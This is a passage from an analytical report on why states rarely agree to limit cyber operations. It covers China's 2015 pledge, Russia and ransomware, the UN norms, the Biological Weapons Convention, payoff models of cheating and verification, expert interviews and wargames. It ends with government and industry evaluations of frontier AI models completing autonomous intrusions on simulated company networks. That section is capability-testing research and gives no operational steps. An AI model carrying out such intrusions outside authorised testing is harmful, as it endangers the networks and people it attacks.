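The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributes it partly to the indictments and the threat of sanctions, and partly to changes inside China, where Xi was putting scattered military hacking units under central command and punishing officers who used state resources for their own profit. Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's co-founder, told Axios that China was physically moving its hackers at the time, so Obama may have benefited from a reorganisation he did not cause. FireEye also saw a further dip just before Xi's visit and suspected that Beijing wanted to spare him embarrassment. When the figures came out, Segal (2016), in *Cyber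 Week in Review*, warned against treating them as proof that the deal was working.

Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge on economic cyber-espionage, and that breaches had fallen by 90 per cent over two years. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compared the 13 groups active after the pledge with the 60 to 70 that researchers had tracked in 2013. That comparison somewhat overstates the decline, since the 13 were only the groups caught inside companies in certain countries.

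Some of the intrusions after the pledge show how hard it was to prove a breach. FireEye watched one group collect data about navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal it. Another group prepared to take a European consultancy's files on technology used in American military projects. Navigation software has both military and civilian uses, so whether the theft broke the pledge depended on who used the data afterwards, which a security firm working inside the victim's network can't see.

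In a RUSI analysis, Lewis writes that the agreement collapsed after a few months, without objection from Washington. The published counts were still low nine months later, which doesn't support so early a collapse. But CrowdStrike reported attempted break-ins at American technology and drug companies within weeks of the pledge, and Lewis may be dating the collapse from the first violations. Alperovitch dated the return of the theft to 2017 and said that it had never entirely stopped, though it had fallen significantly.

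By 2018 most assessments of China's compliance were negative, but they disagreed about how clearly it had broken the pledge. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly violated it. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* called China's adherence "incomplete and imperfect at best". It cited Cloud Hopper, a campaign in which hackers broke into companies that manage other firms' computers and could reach thousands of their clients. According to the South China Morning Post, Rob Joyce of the NSA said in November 2018 that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped dramatically since it was made.

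Joyce's two statements are compatible if China was hacking less but choosing its targets better. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, thinks that is what happened. Much of the work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilful and more selective. He considers the number of attacks the wrong measure, and he is right, because one stolen engine design can do more damage than a hundred clumsy break-ins. He also cites an Australian study that found that China had clearly or probably breached this pledge and similar ones to Australia and Germany.

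CrowdStrike's evidence for 2018 is weaker than headlines about an abandoned pledge suggested. The targets of Chinese hacking it named included telecommunications companies, which any intelligence service would want to enter and which the pledge did not put off limits. The overall record still points to a real fall in Chinese intrusions that started before the pledge, a quiet period of perhaps a year or more, and then a return in a different form.

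In December 2018 the United States charged two men over Cloud Hopper and accused China of breaking its commitment, which Beijing denied. According to Lewis, the two governments also disagreed about what the commitment meant. Both accepted spying on companies for national security, but Chinese officials argued that building up the country's technology was itself a matter of national security. If they were sincere, China could believe it was complying while Washington believed it was cheating, and inspections could not have settled the disagreement.

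Alperovitch thought Xi had mainly feared sanctions on the companies that benefited from the theft. The counts fit his view, since they were lowest when sanctions seemed close, but the reorganisation would explain them almost as well.

### The list handed to Russia in 2021

In May 2021 criminals based in Russia forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. They used ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The next month President Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure, including energy, water, food and finance, that Biden said should be off limits to attack. The list was the US government's own catalogue of critical sectors.

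Putin did not publicly accept the list. The two sides agreed only that their experts would discuss what was off limits and follow up on particular cases, so Russia promised very little. To check Russia's conduct, American investigators could trace attacks, and American officials could hand over suspects' names in the expert talks. Biden said he would know within six months to a year whether the talks had worked.

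Just over two weeks after the summit, the Russian-speaking gang REvil attacked customers of the software firm Kaseya and locked files at up to 1,500 businesses. In September another gang hit a grain cooperative in Iowa. The cooperative told the hackers that it belonged to one of the sixteen sectors, but they replied that it didn't qualify. That month the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown.

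In January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested fourteen alleged members of REvil at Washington's request. An American official said one of them was behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine about six weeks later, and the cooperation ended. The FBI received 649 reports of ransomware attacks on critical sectors in the last seven months of 2021, 870 in 2022 and 1,193 in 2023. These totals include attacks by gangs outside Russia and omit attacks that victims didn't report, but they show no lasting improvement.

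American officials could reasonably conclude that Moscow was able to stop these gangs when it wanted to. Russian officials blamed the United States for the end of the arrests, saying Washington had closed the channel on its own initiative.

Neither side's account shows whether Russia's own agencies respected the list. No major destructive attack by those agencies on American infrastructure has become public. But in January 2024 a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. American prosecutors later said that Russian military intelligence had founded and financed the group.

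### The UN norm on infrastructure

Of the eleven voluntary norms of 2015, the one against damaging critical infrastructure comes closest to a limit on attacks. Nobody checks whether states observe it, so each victim has to argue publicly that a state has violated it.

On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the report that contained the norms. The first of the Ukrainian blackouts that Western governments blame on Sandworm happened the same day. NotPetya and the Viasat attack followed. In 2022, Albania broke off relations with Iran over a cyberattack that had disabled its government's online services.

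Western states may not have kept their promises either. If Israel was behind the attacks on Iran's petrol stations, it struck the kind of service the norm is meant to protect. After the Venezuelan raid in January 2026, President Trump hinted that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas. Pawlak and Painter (2026), in *Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States*, think American cyber operations in Iran and Venezuela will make it harder for Washington to pose as a champion of international law.

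The norm is worded so loosely that each of these governments could admit its attack but deny that it broke the norm. Volt Typhoon's presence in American utilities may not violate the norm, since it has damaged nothing.

According to Litwak and King, the United States and China were negotiating a narrower promise in 2015, a ban on peacetime attacks against each other's infrastructure, which would have been the first cyber arms control agreement. The two countries never concluded one.

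The record of broken norms has not changed governments' positions on a treaty. Russia argues that the norms fail because they are voluntary. Western governments have responded to breaches with sanctions and indictments, and see little reason to expect better conduct under a treaty. Pawlak and Painter consider it highly unlikely that the UN could enforce the norms. Breaches of voluntary norms are also weak evidence of how states would treat a binding rule with penalties.

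### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a much better example for officials who distrust unverified treaties. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation that concealed weapons work. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found the story believable. Western governments learned the scale of the deception only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain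 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat deputy director who later defected, recalled that he and his Soviet colleagues did not believe the United States had given up its biological weapons. They were wrong, but a state that can't check whether its rival is complying may cheat because it assumes the rival is cheating.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheater but would expose drug companies' secrets and American work on defences against germ weapons. Their first objection was technically serious, because a tank that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. Most European allies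 still wanted the protocol.

Less than two months later, the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects, including a CIA effort to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called the work defensive and legal, but inspectors might still have asked awkward questions about it, as they would about a military unit that writes attack code to test its own networks.

The treaty led American officials to fear both that other countries would cheat if there were no inspectors and that inspectors would reveal too much. A government with both fears can accept almost no treaty on a technology that is easy to hide.

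The Soviet case is only partly comparable to cyber operations. The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons in war, so the stockpile was hard to detect. A state that secretly broke a ban on disruptive cyber operations would have to disrupt something, and the victim would probably notice. The Soviet case is therefore a stronger argument against limits on capability than against limits on use or targets.

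### Why one state might comply more than another

The fear of asymmetric compliance rests on the assumption that cheating is harder for some governments than for others. A secret American programme needs the approval of government lawyers and congressional committees, and any of thousands of employees might talk to a reporter. The press reported on Stuxnet's origins within two years of its discovery, and Snowden exposed far more.

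American officials have sometimes held back without having promised to. In 2011 the Obama administration considered opening its air campaign in Libya with a cyberattack on the country's air defences. Litwak and King write that it decided not to for fear of setting a precedent that Russia and others could use.

These restraints are weaker than they appear to officials in Washington. American courts seldom rule on the hacking of foreign networks. Leaks can reveal when a restraint has been broken, but Snowden's did not end American hacking abroad. The caution of 2011 had disappeared by 2026, when the White House boasted of American hackers' part in the raid in Venezuela. By newly authorising private firms, the United States has also given other states grounds to accuse it of using proxies.

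The i-Soon leak of February 2024 gave outsiders a much better view of China's use of contractors. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of the company's employees and two Chinese police officers. They alleged that i-Soon's fee was between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into, and that it dealt with at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus. Sometimes an agency ordered the job, but at other times i-Soon hacked first and then looked for a buyer.

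That practice would weaken any promise not to "knowingly support" theft, because an agency could truthfully say it had not ordered the break-in. Most of the targets in the leaked files were foreign governments, telephone companies and dissidents, so the files do not prove that China broke the 2015 pledge. The leak also shows that Chinese secrets can get out, though no Chinese court or newspaper is likely to investigate them.

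Some breaches may result from poor control rather than bad faith. Chinese hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the state directed them all consistently. One group gave up American targets after 2014, while another kept breaking into chemical companies with the same tools. The state's role is also unclear in the case of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American prosecutors charged three of its staff in November 2017 with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. Researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government.

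Russia relies more on criminals. In 2017 the United States charged two FSB officers with hiring hackers to break into Yahoo, in a theft that affected at least 500 million accounts. Many ransomware programs shut down on computers set to Russian, which suggests that the gangs know not to attack Russian targets. Litwak and King argue that Russia and China both have an interest in keeping patriotic hackers available while denying responsibility for them. A treaty that restricted only government agencies would still allow this.

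### The complaint from Moscow and Beijing

Russian and Chinese officials think the West is better able to cheat, and they have good evidence that it spies through companies. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. Snowden's files showed that the NSA had hacked the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company. In 2023 the FSB accused Apple of helping the NSA infect iPhones in Russia. Apple denied helping, though the Russian security firm Kaspersky had found infections on its own employees' phones.

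If the United States alone promised not to spy on a foreign politician, Britain or another partner could still collect the same information and share it. In 2021 Danish public radio reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had helped the NSA spy on European politicians, including the German chancellor Angela Merkel.

China also objects that the accusations are selective. When an American firm exposed a Chinese army hacking unit in 2013, a foreign ministry spokesman called unfounded accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional". After Snowden's disclosures, the state newspaper Global Times accused the United States of hypocrisy. The complaint has some merit because commercial research has a Western slant. FireEye says that its view of each region depends on its customer base there.

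Beijing can also argue that the line between commercial and national security spying is an American one. The Cipher Brief notes that the distinction makes little sense to leaders of an economy whose most important industries are state-owned. The distinction also suits a country whose companies already lead, since they have less to steal. But Xi accepted the wording in 2015, China repeated it in later agreements with other governments, and G20 leaders endorsed it too. China could have refused the distinction, as it has refused many other Western proposals.

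### What so few cases can show

These four cases are too few and too different to establish how often states cheat. Only one involved a binding promise, which concerned biological weapons. The public also hears about broken promises more than kept ones, because nobody announces the intrusions a government cancels.

These cases make the fear of cheating reasonable. The Soviet Union hid an enormous weapons programme for nearly twenty years, and China's hackers came back after a promise at the highest level. But the cases are much weaker evidence that this fear is why the United States refuses a cyber treaty. In 2001 it turned down stronger checks on a treaty it already belonged to. In 2015 it accepted an almost unverifiable pledge from the rival it most suspected, when keeping its own side required it to give up almost nothing.

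## What models, wargames and expert interviews show

A government can refuse a limit because it expects its rival to cheat, or because it would lose too much even if the rival complied. It may give the same speeches either way. A simple model helps separate the two reasons, because better inspection can remove only the first.

### Why a state might refuse a limit it prefers

This illustrative example uses invented numbers. States A and B are considering a ban on some kind of cyber operation. A would comply, but B might cheat. Each state receives a payoff every period, perhaps a year.

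| What happens in the period | Payoff | Total if it went on for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban | 3 each | 30 each |
| There is no ban | 2 each | 20 each |
| B cheats in secret while A complies | 5 for B, 0 for A | 50 for B, 0 for A |

A payoff next year matters less than one today, so each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. A payoff of 3 each period therefore adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30. If A catches B cheating, the ban ends and both go back to 2 each period.

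If B cheats for one period, it gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If A catches it, B's future from the next period on is worth 20 instead of 30, and that loss of 10 counts as 9 today. B therefore gains on average from cheating when the chance of detection is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent, per period.

Suppose A has an even chance of catching B in each period. If B cheats until it is caught, it can expect a total of 25.5, less than the 30 it gets by complying, so it complies. If the chance of detection is only one in ten, B can expect 35.8 from cheating, so it cheats. (The total V satisfies V = 5 + 0.9 × [(1 − p)V + 20p], where p is the chance of detection. For A, the 5 becomes 0.) A can foresee this and refuses to sign, because a treaty that B breaks would be worth 9.5 to A, compared with 20 for no treaty. Both states therefore lose a ban that they would have preferred.

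Now suppose that A is well ahead and gets 3.5 a period without a ban, while B still gets 2. For A, no ban is worth 35 and a ban is worth 30, so A refuses a ban even with perfect verification. In public, A might still say that nobody could verify the ban, because that sounds better than saying it expects to win, and observers couldn't tell from the refusal alone which reason was real.

On these numbers, B could win the consent of A, the leader, by compensating it, but the ban would need very reliable verification. The two states together earn 6 a period with the ban and 5.5 without it, so the ban gives them an extra half point to share. If B gave A 0.75 a period, for example through trade concessions, A would end up with 3.75 and B with 2.25, and both would be slightly better off than without a ban. But each would then have so little to lose by being caught that it would be tempted to cheat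 unless the chance of detection was at least 8/9.

Shared danger has the opposite effect. If unrestricted cyber operations become so destructive that having no ban is worth only 0.5 a period to each state, B has much more to lose if the deal ends. Even with a one-in-ten chance of detection, B complies, because complying is worth 30 to B and cheating is worth 28.7, although verification is no better than before. This fits Lewis's point that the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow into arms control.

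The example assumes that A ends the deal as soon as it catches B cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually does not do this. It says Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. If A catches B half the time but acts on only two discoveries in five, B's cheating has a 20 per cent chance of ending the deal. That is just below the threshold, so B cheats. The complaint is partly fair, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not withdraw until 2019.

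In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, an essay from the same institute, Trachtenberg (2025) rejects the idea that both sides want a limit. He says the United States wants stability and its opponents want to upset it, so no meaningful agreement could suit both. If he is right, the table gives B too high a payoff from mutual restraint. But Washington and Moscow had opposing aims throughout the Cold War and still signed several agreements, so opposing aims alone do not rule out an agreement.

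### Inspections that reveal too much

If poor detection is the problem, B could invite inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom do this. In their model, B can arm, and A can respond by arming too or by attacking. B also decides whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, A has to rely on spies and satellites. A can offer B concessions in return for restraint.

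For an open deal to work, A needs a good enough chance of detecting a violation, and B needs to be confident that A won't learn so much about B's forces from inspections that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could keep opening up until A was satisfied. Deals fail when A needs more monitoring than B can safely allow.

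Their result depends on bargaining. Arming costs money and can lead to war, so a deal creates savings that the two sides can share, and part of B's share rewards its restraint. Cyber forces are cheap, as the American budget suggests, so limiting them would leave less to share. Most of the benefit would have to come from preventing attacks.

Iraq is the most striking of the historical cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He therefore obstructed inspectors partly to stay alive, but many American officials took this as proof that he had weapons.

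Britain had a similar worry between the world wars. It accepted limits on battleships, which nobody could build in secret, but resisted inspection of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how weak those forces were. The head of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the weakness, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

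The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can verify compliance while protecting military secrets. American officials first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled for closer inspection of fewer places, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

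Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but the inspection problem did not necessarily cause all of the spending. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) also describes the difficulty of proving compliance without helping spies, but he thinks analysts should first ask why adversaries would want to negotiate.

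The problem is probably severe for cyber operations. Inspectors who searched a military network for attack code would also see its defences and weak points, and could report them to their own government. A neutral inspectorate might help, but only if both sides trusted it to keep secrets, and the experience of weapons inspectors in Iraq is discouraging.

*Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), a German computer science thesis, describes the closest thing to the missile sensor. Its system would let governments compare their secret stocks of software flaws in encrypted form and learn only which flaws they have in common. They could then report those flaws to the software's makers and lose little, since a rival could use the same flaws against them. But the system could not make a government enter its best flaws, so it could shrink the stocks without proving that anyone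 had given them up.

The inspection problem also makes a refusal hard to interpret. A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a violation, but it may equally be hiding weakness or secrets unrelated to the treaty.

### What is different about cyber tools

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have limited many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why states limit some weapons and not others. The first is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, which depends on factors such as its size, how it is built and deployed, and how quickly it can be converted. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one item will also see much that is unrelated to the inspection.

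Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, and compared the results with the history of arms control. The table shows typical examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space weapons since 1970: talks but no agreement |

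In the "dead zone" of arms control, states need close inspection to catch cheating, but close inspection would expose too much. Cyber weapons fit this description well because attackers and defenders use the same programs and nearly every office has computers.

A technology can move out of the dead zone or into it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spaceflight. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos and its space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart, and agreements followed. Vaynman and Coe had earlier attributed the agreements to better spy satellites, and both changes probably helped.

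Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to tell from peaceful craft once spacecraft could dock with satellites, because a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck it. In the talks of 1978–79, the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused.

Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for their theory in 23 of their 29 cases. However, they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and some cases are weak evidence. For example, motor vehicles are in the dead zone, but the lack of a treaty on them is easy to explain without the theory. Vaynman and Volpe also treat cyber weapons as a single category from 1969 to 2020, although a rule against causing blackouts would not require anyone to tell military software from civilian software.

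Their main exception, biological weapons, is more relevant to motive. These weapons have been in the dead zone since the 1950s, but states banned them without verification. The American decision of 1969 showed that a government may give up a weapon it thinks is of little use, even if it can't verify that others have done the same. Technology can make a treaty hard to verify, but whether a state signs also depends on how much it wants the weapon.

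In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018), then researchers at West Point's Army Cyber Institute, consider only cyber operations. They first argue that it is hard to measure who is ahead. Missiles can be counted, but code can be copied endlessly, and an attack tool often works against only one particular system. A government that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether a limit would help it. The technology also changes so fast that an agreement might be out of date before it was signed.

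Their best point is that spying to verify an agreement could start the crisis the agreement was meant to prevent. The satellites that watched missiles during the Cold War disturbed nothing on the ground, but a rival that found a monitor inside its networks might mistake it for preparation for an attack.

Violations are also hard to punish. A state may discover a violation months or years late, and it then has to persuade the treaty's other members that it has identified the culprit. It may not have access to a suitable target for cyber retaliation at that moment, and sanctions or military force may look excessive if the violation damaged only data. In the worked example, these difficulties lower the chance that cheating has any consequence, even when the victim detects it.

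Most of these obstacles again apply mainly to limits on capability. Borghard and Lonergan acknowledge that governments have become better at tracing attacks, and they recommend confidence-building measures instead of a treaty. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* cites a definition of arms control that covers anything that weakens the incentive to start fighting or limits the damage. That definition includes confidence-building measures, so the UN directory of contacts, which all five states accept, is already a small piece of cyber arms control.

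### Whether restraint loses ground

In the worked example, a state that keeps a ban loses only when its rival cheats. But Michael Fischerkeller, one of the theorists behind the American doctrine of persistent engagement, thinks restraint itself puts a state at a disadvantage. He developed the argument with Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*.

The doctrine's premise is that rivals gain through many small intrusions, which threats of retaliation don't stop. According to the theory, no state can secure its networks permanently, because software changes daily and new flaws keep appearing. A state that holds back therefore gives its rivals the initiative, and over the years they can shift the balance of power by stealing designs and gaining lasting access to useful systems.

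In the worked example, suppose B keeps what it gained by cheating, so that after A discovers the violation, B gets 3 per period without a ban instead of 2. B then loses nothing when the deal ends, so it will cheat however good A's detection is, and A has no reason to sign.

The theory is most convincing for espionage, because a state keeps the designs it steals. It is less convincing for disruption. Blacking out a city for an evening does not make the attacker permanently stronger, and the attacker may lose its access once engineers investigate. Attackers also gradually lose hidden access as owners replace their equipment. The theory therefore implies that a state could renounce attacks on civilian services and keep spying without losing much ground. The three theorists do expect rivals to develop some unwritten limits through repeated contact, such as staying below the level of armed attack.

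All three have worked for or closely with the American defence establishment, and their theory supports an active Cyber Command. This doesn't make the theory wrong, but it does make its popularity in Washington weak evidence for it. That popularity is fairly good evidence of how American officials see their choices.

Supporters of a binding convention on cyberwar dispute the belief that attackers have the advantage. Governments assume that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must stop every attack, so they build offensive forces, act fast and distrust restraint. But a serious attack on a power grid or a weapons plant takes long preparation and skilled people, and a routine software update can ruin it. Reinhold points out that the war in Ukraine has shown how easily military cyberattacks can fail and how well a decentralised network can withstand them.

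Supporters propose a narrow convention. It would cover only operations that a state directs or controls with the intent to kill or injure people or seriously damage vital systems. It would not cover spying, theft or website defacement. States would have to agree on what counts as serious damage, but setting a clear threshold would matter more than exactly where they set it. Supporters also think a treaty would strengthen deterrence, because other governments would find it easier to join in punishing an attack that was plainly illegal. They point out that critics raised similar objections to earlier arms treaties that states went on to conclude.

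Strong defences make a treaty less risky for states, but they also reduce the need for one, so their effect on the case for a treaty is less straightforward than its supporters suggest. In the worked example, if good defences cut B's payoff from cheating from 5 to 4, the chance of detection needed to deter B from cheating falls from 2/9 to 1/9. But if they also raise the payoff from having no ban from 2 to 2.5, the necessary chance rises back to 2/9.

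Burgers and Robinson (2018), by contrast, argue in *Keep Dreaming* that no state has a reason to restrain its own cyber industry alone, because controls would burden local firms and send skilled people abroad. If many states agreed to restrain themselves, each would be tempted to cheat or to let the others bear the burden. Burgers and Robinson recall that when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, opponents printed the code in a book and on T-shirts.

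The encryption story is a good argument against controlling code, but the narrow convention would not restrict code. Their claim that victims can rarely trace an attack is also weaker now, since governments publicly name attackers quite often. Their most durable point is that cyber weapons have caused nothing like the horror that chemical weapons had caused in Europe by 1918, so the public puts little pressure on governments to ban them. In the worked example, this keeps the payoff from having no ban high.

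The supporters therefore have a reasonable answer to the claim that a cyber treaty is impossible. States could define a narrow one, and victims would notice the worst violations. But that treaty wouldn't forbid pre-positioning, and the supporters' argument doesn't explain why a state that expects to win without a treaty would want one.

### Ten expert interviews

In *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) of the Technical University of Darmstadt asked ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland what stands in the way of such control. The experts included academics and people involved in making policy. The researchers interviewed them online in December 2021 and January 2022, using prepared questions with room for others, and kept them anonymous.

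The team then sorted passages from the transcripts by topic, using 13 topics from the existing literature and six they added as they read. The experts cited the lack of political will and the lack of agreed definitions far more often than any other obstacles. More than half mentioned definitions, and some denied that cyber weapons exist. The experts also often raised the difficulty of verification and the overlap between civilian and military tools. One contrasted the large plants needed for a chemical weapons programme with a cyber programme, which "could literally be one laptop".

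The experts put more weight on political will than the academic literature did. One said governments are "not going to give up the advantage" that these tools give them in war, intelligence and corporate espionage. The same expert also said that governments either won't surrender tools that may become very useful or are "afraid that their competitors will cheat and lie". The expert didn't choose between these two motives, which the worked example separates.

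Several of the experts assumed that a devastating attack would make governments more willing to negotiate, as greater danger does in the example. One thought that states with cyber forces could realistically agree on which targets are acceptable. Reinhold and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and recommend rules about behaviour and its results rather than about technology. They also observe that tracing attacks had become routine, though it had seemed nearly impossible a decade earlier.

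Ten interviewees cannot represent expert opinion, and the researchers did not claim that they do. Reinhold lists other weaknesses. Most interviewees had a background in political science, all came from wealthy Western countries, and nobody independently repeated the sorting to check it. Some had also written the literature that supplied the team's topics, so the broad agreement between the interviews and the literature is unsurprising. The interviews finished just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

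The questions may have influenced the answers too. The published guide includes questions about the main challenges and, for experts who think cyber arms control is impossible, about the unsolvable problems. It doesn't include questions about why a particular government refuses, or whether that government would sign if those problems were solved. An expert who cites definitions and verification is describing what makes a treaty hard to write, which may not be what a minister cares about.

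A more basic limit of the study as evidence about the five states is that experts outside government can only report what they think governments think. Nobody in the sample came from Russia, China, the United Kingdom or Israel. The experts' emphasis on political will is still useful, because one might have expected verification specialists to blame verification first.

### What players do in wargames

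Wargames put people in the position of decision-makers and record their choices. The largest academic study of cyber weapons and nuclear crises is *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (*International Organization*, 2023). Its 580 players worked in small groups, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another.

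The researchers varied what each group knew about cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command systems, the networks through which leaders control nuclear weapons. Some groups learned that their own system was vulnerable, some that they had a secret way into the enemy's system, some both, and some neither. Because the crisis was otherwise the same, the researchers could attribute differences between the groups' plans to this information.

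Players with vulnerable command systems mostly did not panic and launch first, although many strategists had feared that states in that position would. More worryingly, groups with a way into the enemy's system grew overconfident and planned more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. Groups with a vulnerability were more inclined to let commanders launch without further orders or to automate part of the process, and either choice raises the risk of an accident.

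The game did not include a treaty, so it can't show whether the players would have signed one. It does suggest why a narrow ban on hacking nuclear command systems would be valuable but hard to get. Access to those systems makes a crisis more dangerous for both sides, but the side that has it underestimates the risk and plans around the advantage it sees, which a ban would require it to give up.

Wargames about general crises point to much less danger. Schneider earlier reviewed games that American officers and officials played at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Players were reluctant to launch cyberattacks before conventional fighting began, and they seldom escalated after suffering one. In survey experiments that Schneider published with Sarah Kreps in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

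If leaders react in the same way, they probably don't think cyber operations are likely to lead to a major war. That belief would help keep the peace, but it would also weaken the demand for a treaty. In the worked example, it corresponds to a fairly good payoff without a ban, which makes both cheating and refusal more attractive.

Wargame players are imperfect substitutes for leaders. They risk nothing, the game ends in an afternoon, and their invented country has no voters, generals or history of grievances. Players who read on a briefing card that a secret way into the enemy's network will work may also believe it more readily than a president who has heard such promises before would, which could partly explain the players' overconfidence in the nuclear game.

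Players' experience may affect their decisions less than one would think. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded to a change in circumstances in much the same way. That supports using inexperienced players to study how a secret advantage changes behaviour. It gives less reason to trust how aggressively they act, and it can't replace evidence from Moscow or Beijing, where researchers have little chance of persuading serving officials to play.

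## How a lead in AI changes what a limit would cost

How much a state would lose under a limit depends partly on how far ahead it is. Outsiders can't rank the five states' hackers with much confidence, but they can compare AI models, because government institutes and private firms test models on hacking tasks and publish many of the scores. American models score highest on most of these tests, and Chinese models are some months behind.

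### What the best models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on two kinds of hacking work. Narrow tasks each check one skill, such as working out how a program operates without its source code. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks where a model starts with a foothold inside and has to carry out the rest of the intrusion on its own.

AISI estimates how long each narrow task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of every eight months the previous November. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later beat even this faster trend. The pace is uncertain because only six of the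 tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models did so well on those six that AISI could barely measure their ability.

The Last Ones is a cyber range of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, but nobody defends the network and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Britain's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands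 a response* (2026).

Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models, runs a test closer to real operations, in which models try to find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but solved none in the top "elite" grade. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the grades are approximate. The improvement is large however one grades the tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 per cent on all three.

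### How far behind China is

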